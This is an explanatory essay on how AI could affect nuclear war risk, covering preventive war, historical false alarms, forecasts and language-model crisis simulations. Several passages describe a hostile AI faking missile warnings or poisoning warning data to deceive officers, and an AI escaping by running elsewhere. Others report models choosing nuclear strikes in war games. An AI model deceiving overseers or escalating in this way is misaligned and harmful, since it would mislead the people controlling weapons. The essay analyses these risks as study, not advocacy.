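A government might also go to war over AI before the technology affects its missiles. States have sometimes started preventive wars, fighting now because they expect to be weaker later. An AI race could create an unusually strong motive for such a war. If AI systems improved their successors faster and faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion, a small lead could become overwhelming within months. A government that expected its rival to gain such a lead might conclude that it would never have a better chance to act.

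Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence based on this motive, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state would be discouraged from making a bid for AI dominance because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and then corrupt a training run through a covert cyberattack. If that failed, they could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on which kinds of project would provoke sabotage, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

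Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it must act before its rival succeeds, using intelligence about computer programs it cannot see. If it acts too early, it attacks a project that might have been harmless, but if it waits for proof, the project may already have produced a system that can defend itself or run elsewhere. The rival also has a reason to conceal its progress, which makes both errors more likely.

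Rendall and colleagues also question whether cyberattacks would be enough, and the data centres that matter most are in China and the United States, both of which have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

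Such an attack could lead to nuclear use through several ordinary military decisions. Suppose sabotage fails, and one state fires conventional missiles at a data centre on its rival's territory. The rival cannot be sure that the missiles carry conventional warheads or that the data centre is their only target. If it waits and then retaliates with conventional weapons, it might bomb the bases and radars used in the attack. Some of those radars may also give warning of nuclear attack, so the first state would be less able to detect one when it had more reason to expect it.

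The risk would grow if sabotage only delayed projects, because the attacker would have to repeat it. Suppose, for illustration, that each act of sabotage had a 20% chance of leading to physical strikes, those strikes had a 20% chance of starting a wider war, and that war had a 10% chance of becoming nuclear. One act would then carry a 0.4% chance of nuclear war, and ten acts with the same odds would carry a total chance of nearly 4%. A government might accept a 0.4% risk in exchange for a delay of several months without noticing that it had begun a policy of repeated sabotage with a total risk of nearly 4%.

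A war over AI could also begin in Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. China claims the island, and China and the United States already regard it as the most likely cause of a war between them. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into fighting. If fighting broke out, China's missile forces would face the most capable American sensors and weapons under the conditions its military researchers fear.

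For now, the strongest motive for preventive war is missing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and they say the United States, which has allowed some advanced chips to go to China, has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. They warn that believing in a race could still start one. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to compete for a lead and then use it to make AI safe, but his plan would work only if China did not attack while falling behind, which Rendall and colleagues consider a lot to assume.

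Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), also questions what the winner would gain. It argues that a race would add to nuclear instability, partly by speeding up military automation and leaving governments less time in a crisis, and that spies might soon copy whatever gave the leading state its advantage. If leads are likely to be brief, a state that is behind has less reason to start a war. But it would have to know that the lead was likely to be brief, and governments in a race tend to keep both their advances and their thefts secret.

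### Arsenals as a check on a state that leads in AI

If AI does not undermine second strikes, nuclear weapons may prevent a different disaster, in which the only state with AGI conquers its rivals. Goldstein and Salib imagine that such a state could use AGI to do the work of millions of brilliant scientists on new weapons and to pilot millions of drones. It might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up, but it would have a strong reason not to attack a rival that could still destroy its cities in retaliation. On this view, the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world as long as nuclear deterrence holds.

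Existing inequalities between nuclear states give some support to the idea that arsenals could restrain a state with an AI advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States has struggled to make either government do what it wants, which they attribute largely to the two countries' nuclear weapons. But the United States has not been trying to conquer either country, and its failures in trade or diplomacy have other causes. An AI advantage could also grow much faster than an economic one, leaving a weaker state less time to adjust its defences.

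A nuclear arsenal deters attacks on its owner's territory much better than attacks on other countries. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Russia did not believe the United States would risk its own cities to defend it. Goldstein and Salib expect a state with AGI to win such proxy wars, and perhaps fight more of them, while avoiding invasions of states with intact nuclear arsenals. In their example, a United States that had lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory but probably could not use nuclear threats to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Wars might therefore become more common under nuclear deterrence without total war becoming much more likely. States with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally would have the least protection.

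The earlier calculation of added risk left out this possible benefit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one state gains an overwhelming lead in AI, and that it would then start a catastrophic war of conquest in 20% of cases if nobody had nuclear weapons, but in only 5% if today's arsenals existed. The arsenals would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. In the earlier examples, they added 0.6 points through hostile AI and 3 points through the effects of narrow AI. On balance they would still add risk, but anyone who considered the 3 points too high, or conquest more likely, could reasonably conclude that abolishing the weapons would make the world more dangerous. All of these figures are invented except Guest's estimate of a 30% relative increase, which was used to calculate the 3 points.

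There are reasons to discount this benefit. It would disappear if AI undermined second strikes, which is when a weaker state would need it most, and the leading state would still have its own weapons. Trying to preserve it might also lead governments to install the automatic launch systems that Goldstein and Salib fear. Rendall and colleagues go further and describe the eventual failure of nuclear deterrence as a statistical near-certainty. If so, the arsenals postpone some wars but make another one much worse. Postponement could still be valuable if AI's most dangerous period were short, because thirty years of restraint might give states enough time to agree on rules for the technology.

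A state does not need an arsenal as large as today's to deter conquest. A few dozen warheads would threaten almost any attacker with unbearable losses if they were certain to survive and reach their targets. That certainty is hard to achieve with a small force, which the table of launchers suggests is the easiest to eliminate, so a government that feared AI would resist the reductions that would do most to limit the damage from a war. Spreading a few warheads over many hidden launchers would help, but the state would then have more crews and weapons to control.

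Deterrence would also protect a reckless government, much as it would protect one under an AI's influence. If a nuclear state were about to lose control of a powerful system and refused to shut it down, other states could offer help or impose sanctions, but they would hesitate to use force.

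## The historical record and expert forecasts: how likely nuclear war is without advanced AI

Deterrence theory explains why AI might make nuclear war more or less likely, but the overhang argument also needs a baseline estimate of how likely nuclear war is without advanced AI. If that baseline were 1%, for example, Guest's 30% increase from narrow AI would add only 0.3 percentage points. Past crises and false alarms give some idea of the baseline, as do surveys of nuclear specialists and skilled forecasters. The false alarms also show which safeguards worked, and therefore what an AI might have changed.

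### Cuba, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces hunted Soviet submarines without knowing that some carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that Valentin Savitsky, the captain of the submarine B-59, could have used its nuclear torpedo on the night of 27 October. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, remembered Savitsky shouting that they would die but sink their pursuers. In Orlov's account, which Mozgovoi published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky then consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

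How close Savitsky came to firing is uncertain. Orlov also described him ordering the crew to assemble the torpedo, a claim that the National Security Archive calls controversial. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, played down the danger and his own part in averting it. He was more worried about what happened on the surface, where an American aircraft's searchlights blinded the men on the bridge. Arkhipov said Savitsky might have dived at once, without asking whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or around it.

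The crew lacked reliable information about whether a war had begun, and an AI adviser would have lacked it too. It might have been better able than a dazzled man to recognize warning fire. But if its designers had assumed that any American attack meant war, it might also have recommended firing the torpedo. By Orlov's account, a conversation among three officers prevented the launch, so an AI would have been most dangerous if Savitsky had consulted it instead of the other officers.

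On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane on an Arctic flight strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it. A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba, and President Kennedy chose not to retaliate. Modern navigation software would probably have kept the first plane on course. An automated system that followed existing plans for retaliation would have made the second incident worse, because Kennedy prevented escalation by setting those plans aside.

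### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, William Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that 250 Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Odom, who was Brzezinski's military assistant, soon called again to say that there were 2,200. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, which says that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to report that other warning systems had detected no launches.

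The attack was a simulation that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, used to test its computers. It had somehow reached the live displays. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) ranks the incident among the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. An AI could have spotted the contradiction in seconds if it had compared the displays with the satellites and radars, but if it had seen only the simulated data, it would probably have confirmed the attack, since programmers had written the simulation to resemble a real one.

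In the summer of 1980, a chip worth 46 cents failed at NORAD. To check that its communication lines were working, NORAD constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, which was normally a row of zeros. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened on 3 June:

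| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | A screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | The command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:37 | A screen at the Pentagon shows 200 missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command centres |
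| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the conference to the next level of seriousness |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 2:58 | The alert ends |

According to a Senate report, every command post already believed the data were false when the duty officer raised the level at 2:49. Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), was reassuring about the officers' judgment. The boards that showed the false numbers also showed that no satellite or radar had detected anything, so the officers had suspected a mistake from the start. The alarm still lasted 33 minutes. The fault returned on 6 June, when a software fix failed to catch it and the bomber crews started their engines again.

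The officers were hampered more by procedures that kept going after the information had become clear than by a lack of information. Software that compared the sensor readings with the missile count might have ended the alarm almost at once. But *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests imagining that the screen had shown an AI's assessment of the situation instead of a number. In that case, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the AI had reached its conclusion.

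### The Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow, where he had to judge whether warnings from a new satellite system were genuine. The system reported one American launch and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight caused the false alarm. The satellite, the sun and a missile base in Montana had lined up, so high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight that looked like the glare of rocket engines.

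Petrov reported a false alarm, reasoning that the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, technicians also told him they could not find the missiles by radar or telescope, although his screen rated the warning as highly reliable.

Petrov had no power to launch anything, although he is often said to have saved the world. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the warning. Soviet forces were also organized mainly to retaliate after an attack, so the leadership would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Some specialists are less confident and think leaders with only minutes to decide would have fired.

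An AI in Petrov's place would probably have made the same mistake as the satellite system's software. The system had entered service that year, so its designers had little data on rare reflections from which an AI could have learned. An AI trained on the natural phenomena that Russia recorded over the next fifteen years might have done better than a person. Petrov relied instead on his belief that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. That belief served him well, but it would not protect anyone from deliberate deception, because an AI trying to convince an officer of an attack could fake the signals of hundreds of missiles.

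In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the crews. The warning reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. An AI that searched government messages for announced launches could have identified the rocket immediately, but an AI connected only to the radar would have had no more information than the crews.

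In each of the false alarms from 1979 to 1995, better information eventually contradicted the first report. An AI deliberately causing a false alarm would try to falsify that information too, so these cases are better evidence about faulty AI than about hostile AI. At RAND workshops described by the World Economic Forum, experts warned that an adversary could also corrupt an AI warning system's training data, for example by behaving oddly to set false precedents. Other experts hoped that AI might eventually become reliable enough to save people from bad decisions made under pressure.

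### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

In the 1980s the Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and cut their communications before they could respond. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter as a semi-automatic system that could act only under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

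In this account, people still took the last step, but Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that so few people held this power and that so much of the process was automatic. It is still uncertain how much discretion the officers had. The system may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, but only Russian documents could show how it has changed.

Perimeter could have reduced some risks of war by mistake. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation would follow even if they waited and died. A false radar signal would not have met its conditions, which included signs of actual explosions. The danger lay in situations its designers had not foreseen, such as a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure. If a state replaced the bunker crew with an AI, nobody would be left to notice that the situation was unusual.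 By this account, Perimeter is a precedent for automating much of the process, but not for handing the final decision to a machine.

### Why the record cannot give a precise risk

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is consistent with a wide range of annual risks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been 92%. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 5% about 2%. The record is good evidence against an annual risk of 5%, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%.

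Counting near misses does not help much without knowing how likely each one was to lead to war. Six incidents with a 1% chance each would carry a total risk of about 6%, but at 10% each the total would be 47%. Brown trusted human safeguards to prevent a disaster. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the same alarms might have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed cheap chips to avoid admitting that the organization had failed.

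Secrecy makes even the number of incidents uncertain. A false alarm on 28 May 1980 briefly showed 9,000 missiles on one screen, but the public did not learn of it until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo in 2012. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts another incident, in which Odom heard that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile and wondered how to use his remaining four or five minutes. Much less is public about alarms in the Soviet Union, and less still about those in the other nuclear states.

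The record is also distorted because only survivors can study near misses. If nuclear war killed four-fifths of the people in each of 50 out of 100 copies of the world, 83% of everyone left alive would live in a world without a war and might conclude that deterrence was safe. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The distortion would be greatest if nuclear war killed everyone, but the physical models do not show that outcome.

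### What forecasters expect

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, ran the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

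The participants also estimated the chance of three kinds of nuclear explosion by 2030, excluding tests. In an accidental explosion, safeguards fail and a weapon goes off without an order. In an inadvertent one, a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A deliberate explosion results from a decision based on accurate information.

| Explosion by 2030 | Chance, median expert | Chance, median superforecaster | Effect on experts' forecast of nuclear catastrophe |
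|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1.0% | 0.05% | none |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times as likely |
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4 times as likely |

If an AI caused a launch through a false warning, the launch would be inadvertent. Experts thought inadvertent use slightly more likely than deliberate use, while superforecasters thought it a fifth as likely. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters would therefore start with a much lower estimate for the false-warning route. However, most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that could be settled within six months.

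The median participant would not have raised their forecast of catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect. Guest, by contrast, attributed almost half of narrow AI's effect to weaker second-strike forces. The two views are in tension but compatible, since the survey asked about changes by 2030 and some participants thought easier detection would matter.

Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus gave a higher figure for a less severe event. In January 2024 they put the chance of any nuclear detonation in war before 2050 at 29%, according to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*. They also gave a 39% chance that a war with at least one fatal detonation would involve more than 100 detonations, and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Multiplying each by the 29% gives about an 11% chance of a war with more than 100 detonations and a 3% chance of one with more than 1,000.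 The 35% in *When Bits Split Atoms* is therefore close to some forecasts of any nuclear use, but far above most forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2024 nuclear survey, had earlier compared nuclear weapons with AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity. The nuclear figures come from the institute's own reports, the totals from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes the Economist.

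| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 8% | 4% |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The group of experts differs from row to row, and only twelve of them specialized in nuclear risk. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as one from AI, but both they and the experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Both groups' nuclear forecasts fit the physical models fairly well, since extinction is much less likely than catastrophe in the forecasts and in the models.

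Forecasters disagreed deeply around these medians. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion did not bring experts and superforecasters closer to agreement in most categories, though the organizers had hoped it would. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month. Their highest estimate was four million times their lowest.

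Estimates of extinction vary even more. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* puts the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, roughly ten million times lower than the tournament's experts did. The calculation assumes that a worldwide food shortage would have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Physical models support a low number, but they cannot distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand. The essay concludes that donors worried about extinction should support work on AI rather than work on preventing nuclear war. That advice treats the two dangers as separate, which would be a mistake if an AI started a nuclear war.

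### Counting a nuclear war that AI starts

Suppose that out of 100 equally likely futures, 5 contain a nuclear catastrophe without AI involvement, 8 contain an AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons, and 2 contain a nuclear war that an AI starts. The total chance of catastrophe is 15%. Adding the estimates from a nuclear survey and an AI survey may give a different total, depending on whether respondents to each survey count the last two futures.

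| Where respondents count the AI-started war | Nuclear risk | AI risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under both headings | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| Under nuclear only | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| Under AI only | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Under neither | 5% | 8% | 13% |

The middle two rows give the right total but different impressions of how much the arsenals contribute. Removing the weapons would prevent catastrophe in seven of the futures if nothing else changed, but the third row shows only five. Estimating the added risk requires a separate figure for the two overlapping futures, which neither kind of survey collects.

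A nuclear war started by an AI would count under both nuclear questions. Williams and colleagues asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" without restricting the cause, and they describe the tournament's question as covering cases where nuclear weapons reduce the population by at least 10%. Digital Watch reports that the AI forecasts were for an "AI-caused" catastrophe, which could also include such a war, so adding the tournament's nuclear and AI figures risks counting it twice. But respondents do not always think of everything a question covers. A nuclear specialist may have been thinking of Russia and Taiwan, and an AI specialist of engineered diseases, in which case neither would have counted a nuclear war started by an AI.

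The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) comes closer to addressing AI and nuclear risk together. The institute worked with Metaculus to have professional forecasters judge which measures could build trust between states, including over AI in nuclear command. Their judgments help in choosing policies, but they don't estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war.

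The 2024 nuclear survey does give an indirect clue. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk would change if the five permanent members of the UN Security Council jointly assessed the dangers of AI in nuclear command and suspended its high-risk uses. The median expert expected a 20% reduction and the median superforecaster 7%. These reductions would lower the experts' median forecast of the risk by 2045 from 5% to 4%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to 0.93%.

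Guest's estimate leads to a similar result for the experts. If their 5% already includes a 30% increase from narrow AI, the risk without AI would be about 3.8%, and AI would account for the other 1.2 percentage points. For superforecasters, it would account for about 0.2 points. Both are well below the 3 points in the earlier example, which assumed a 10% risk over thirty years. Neither method covers the risk from a hostile AI far more capable than today's. Guest assumed no transformative AI would arrive, and the survey's policy question concerned only AI that governments install in their own command systems.

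## Experiments: language models and people in simulated nuclear crises

Forecasts of AI's effect on nuclear risk rest mostly on judgment. Some researchers have tried to observe part of that effect by having large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead imaginary countries through nuclear crises. Others have asked people how they would respond to a nuclear threat if a computer, not a leader, controlled the launch. In the best-known result, models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but that figure depends heavily on the game's rules and on what counts as use.

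### An early experiment with eight nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models available in 2023. They ran 150 simulations, some starting after an invasion or a cyberattack and others with no conflict. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight imaginary nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations had histories and goals that resembled those of real countries. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models they were in a simulation.

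GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions when the simulation began without a conflict. Its eight nations took almost 600 actions per simulation, so they averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes in each two-week simulation. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, even when nobody had attacked them, and some simulations escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not have predicted.

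The fifth model was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7% of its actions, or roughly 20 per simulation, were nuclear strikes. It once justified an attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it." Some of its strikes may reflect confusion more than aggression, since a model without this training follows instructions less precisely. Still, the contrast with GPT-4 suggests that training can greatly reduce a model's use of nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that people can undo such training fairly easily.

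### Payne's crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had newer models play against each other in a two-sided crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a fear of surprise attack.

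On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options: eight concessions, a return to the starting positions, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Payne gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. A limited strike on a military target had a value of 450.

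The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side whose step was replaced knew that it was an accident.

Counting both sides of the game against itself, each model played 14 sides:

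| Model | Wins in 12 games against other models | Sides that reached 450 or more | Sides that reached 850 or more | Sides that reached 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident, after choosing steps worth 725 and 950. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most conciliatory step any model took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

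GPT-5.2 reached 450 and won far more often when a game had a deadline. In the nine games without one, which could last 40 turns, it reached 450 on only one of the six sides it played and lost all four games against other models. The other twelve games had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, though many ended sooner. GPT-5.2 played in eight of them, reached 450 every time and won six. In a contest for minerals with one turn left, its reasoning was that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that it was otherwise certain to lose, and it won after choosing a limited strike.

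### What the 95% counts

Payne reports two different results as 95%, or 20 of the 21 games. The first is that both sides made at least a nuclear signal, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The second is that at least one side took a step worth 450 or more, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. The AI Frontiers commentary says that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which a reader could take to mean 95% of their decisions.

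The share of decisions was much smaller. Payne counted 28 times that models chose a step worth 450 or more before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11%. The share of games is much higher because one such step was enough for a game to count, and games lasted almost 16 turns on average.

The steps worth 850 and 950 are above 450 but are threats to destroy cities, not strikes, so a side that went straight from conventional war to such a threat would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne notes that models made these threats three times before anyone had carried out a nuclear strike, so the number of games with an actual strike could be as low as 17, or 81%. That is still a high rate, but few of the strikes were attacks on cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and it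 was deliberate in only one of them.

### Why the models escalated

The rules rewarded escalation. A side that made a concession while its opponent pressed forward lost territory, which may explain the absence of concessions more simply than the explanations Payne considers, such as an effect of training. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, whereas a real state with a secure second strike could retaliate after being attacked. A model that used nuclear weapons to win was therefore playing sensibly. But the rules did not force models to escalate, and GPT-5.2 lost game after game because it held back.

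The scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear use. In the surprise-attack scenario, each side read that its opponent might launch within hours, that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant certain destruction. The games with deadlines had more desperate stories, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would show how much of GPT-5.2's change came from the deadline.

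The surprise-attack scenario is the closest the game comes to a false alarm, because both sides received the same warning before either had done anything. Claude noted that its intelligence was only moderately certain and that acting on a mistake could start the war it wanted to prevent. Stanislav Petrov had similar doubts in 1983. Claude opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini launched an all-out attack on GPT-5.2 on the fourth turn, but GPT-5.2 had already begun using nuclear weapons, so Gemini was not responding to the warning alone. These games show that models can react to such a warning in opposite ways, but there are too few of them to show how often any model would believe one.

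The reassuring results also come from few games. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 games, but a model with a 19% chance of doing so in each game would still avoid it in all 14 about one time in twenty. Some of the differences between models are probably real. OpenAI's models were also cooperative and Google's Gemini was also ruthless in an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. But such tendencies are a poor guide to new situations. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, for example, did not predict its behavior in games with them. Payne also warned that newer versions, which might behave differently, would soon replace all three models.

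The two experiments do not establish that models became more aggressive between 2023 and 2026, because their scenarios differed. Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations with peaceful options and, in some runs, no conflict. Payne put two nuclear rivals into a crisis that one of them had to win.

### Are people more cautious?

No people played Payne's game. He compared the models with the historical record since 1945, when leaders knew that real cities were at stake. People playing for points under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons freely, so the game does not establish that AI models are more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. That claim appeared in a *New York Post* headline, and AI Frontiers calls it accurate.

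Other evidence also suggests that people are more cautious. Rivera and colleagues cite war games in which human players took more steps to calm a conflict than the models Rivera's team tested. They also cite Emery, who found that highly computer-automated war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. He suggested that computer models take too little account of the moral and other non-material harms of war.

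Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison, testing language models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. The models also failed to adjust properly to different kinds of opponent.

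This sensitivity to wording makes it hard to say how aggressive a model is in general. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that different instructions or further training could have made their models either safer or more dangerous. A military could use instructions and training to make its own system more cautious. But it would need to test the system in many situations, because instructions that worked in a slow crisis might fail when defeat looked likely.

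### Would automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A state might also deliberately hand a launch decision to a machine to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably be suicidal. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because the other driver can see that the first can no longer swerve. A leader who gave a computer control of the launch would be doing something similar.

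An experiment tested the idea on people in the United Kingdom. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom or other European members of NATO if the alliance attacks its forces there with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that President Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

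The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a preprint of the same research, reports about 400 in each group. Participants who read about the automated system estimated the chance of Russian nuclear use to be about 12 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Russia's red line (20%, compared with 10.9% of the other group). But 42% to 47% of participants still supported crossing it. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia or on their support for military spending.

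A second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. It used less dramatic wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, the researchers showed both versions of the threat to 117 members of Parliament. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the combined evidence from the three studies as "somewhat inconsistent", although each study gave at least some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an August article for general readers, states the result with fewer reservations.

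In a real crisis, NATO might not know whether the machine was on, and Putin could be bluffing, as Guest noted of such claims. The scenario ruled out these doubts, so the experiments probably overstate how much an announcement alone would achieve. Answering a survey is also very different from deciding whether to defend an ally. But the answers show a reason to automate that doesn't depend on how well a machine makes decisions.

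A state that acted on this reason would remove an important safeguard against error. Unlike Perimeter, the system in the scenario could fire after detecting conventional aircraft, without anyone checking whether the report made sense. An AI trying to cause a launch would then only have to deceive the sensors.

The gain from automation may be too small to justify the danger. Suppose automation raises the chance that NATO gives way from 50% to 55% but adds a 2% chance of a mistaken launch. In a hundred such crises, the leader would win about five more confrontations and start about two nuclear wars by accident. Few leaders would knowingly accept those odds, but one who believed the system was reliable might overlook the risk of a mistaken launch.

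### Advice without authority

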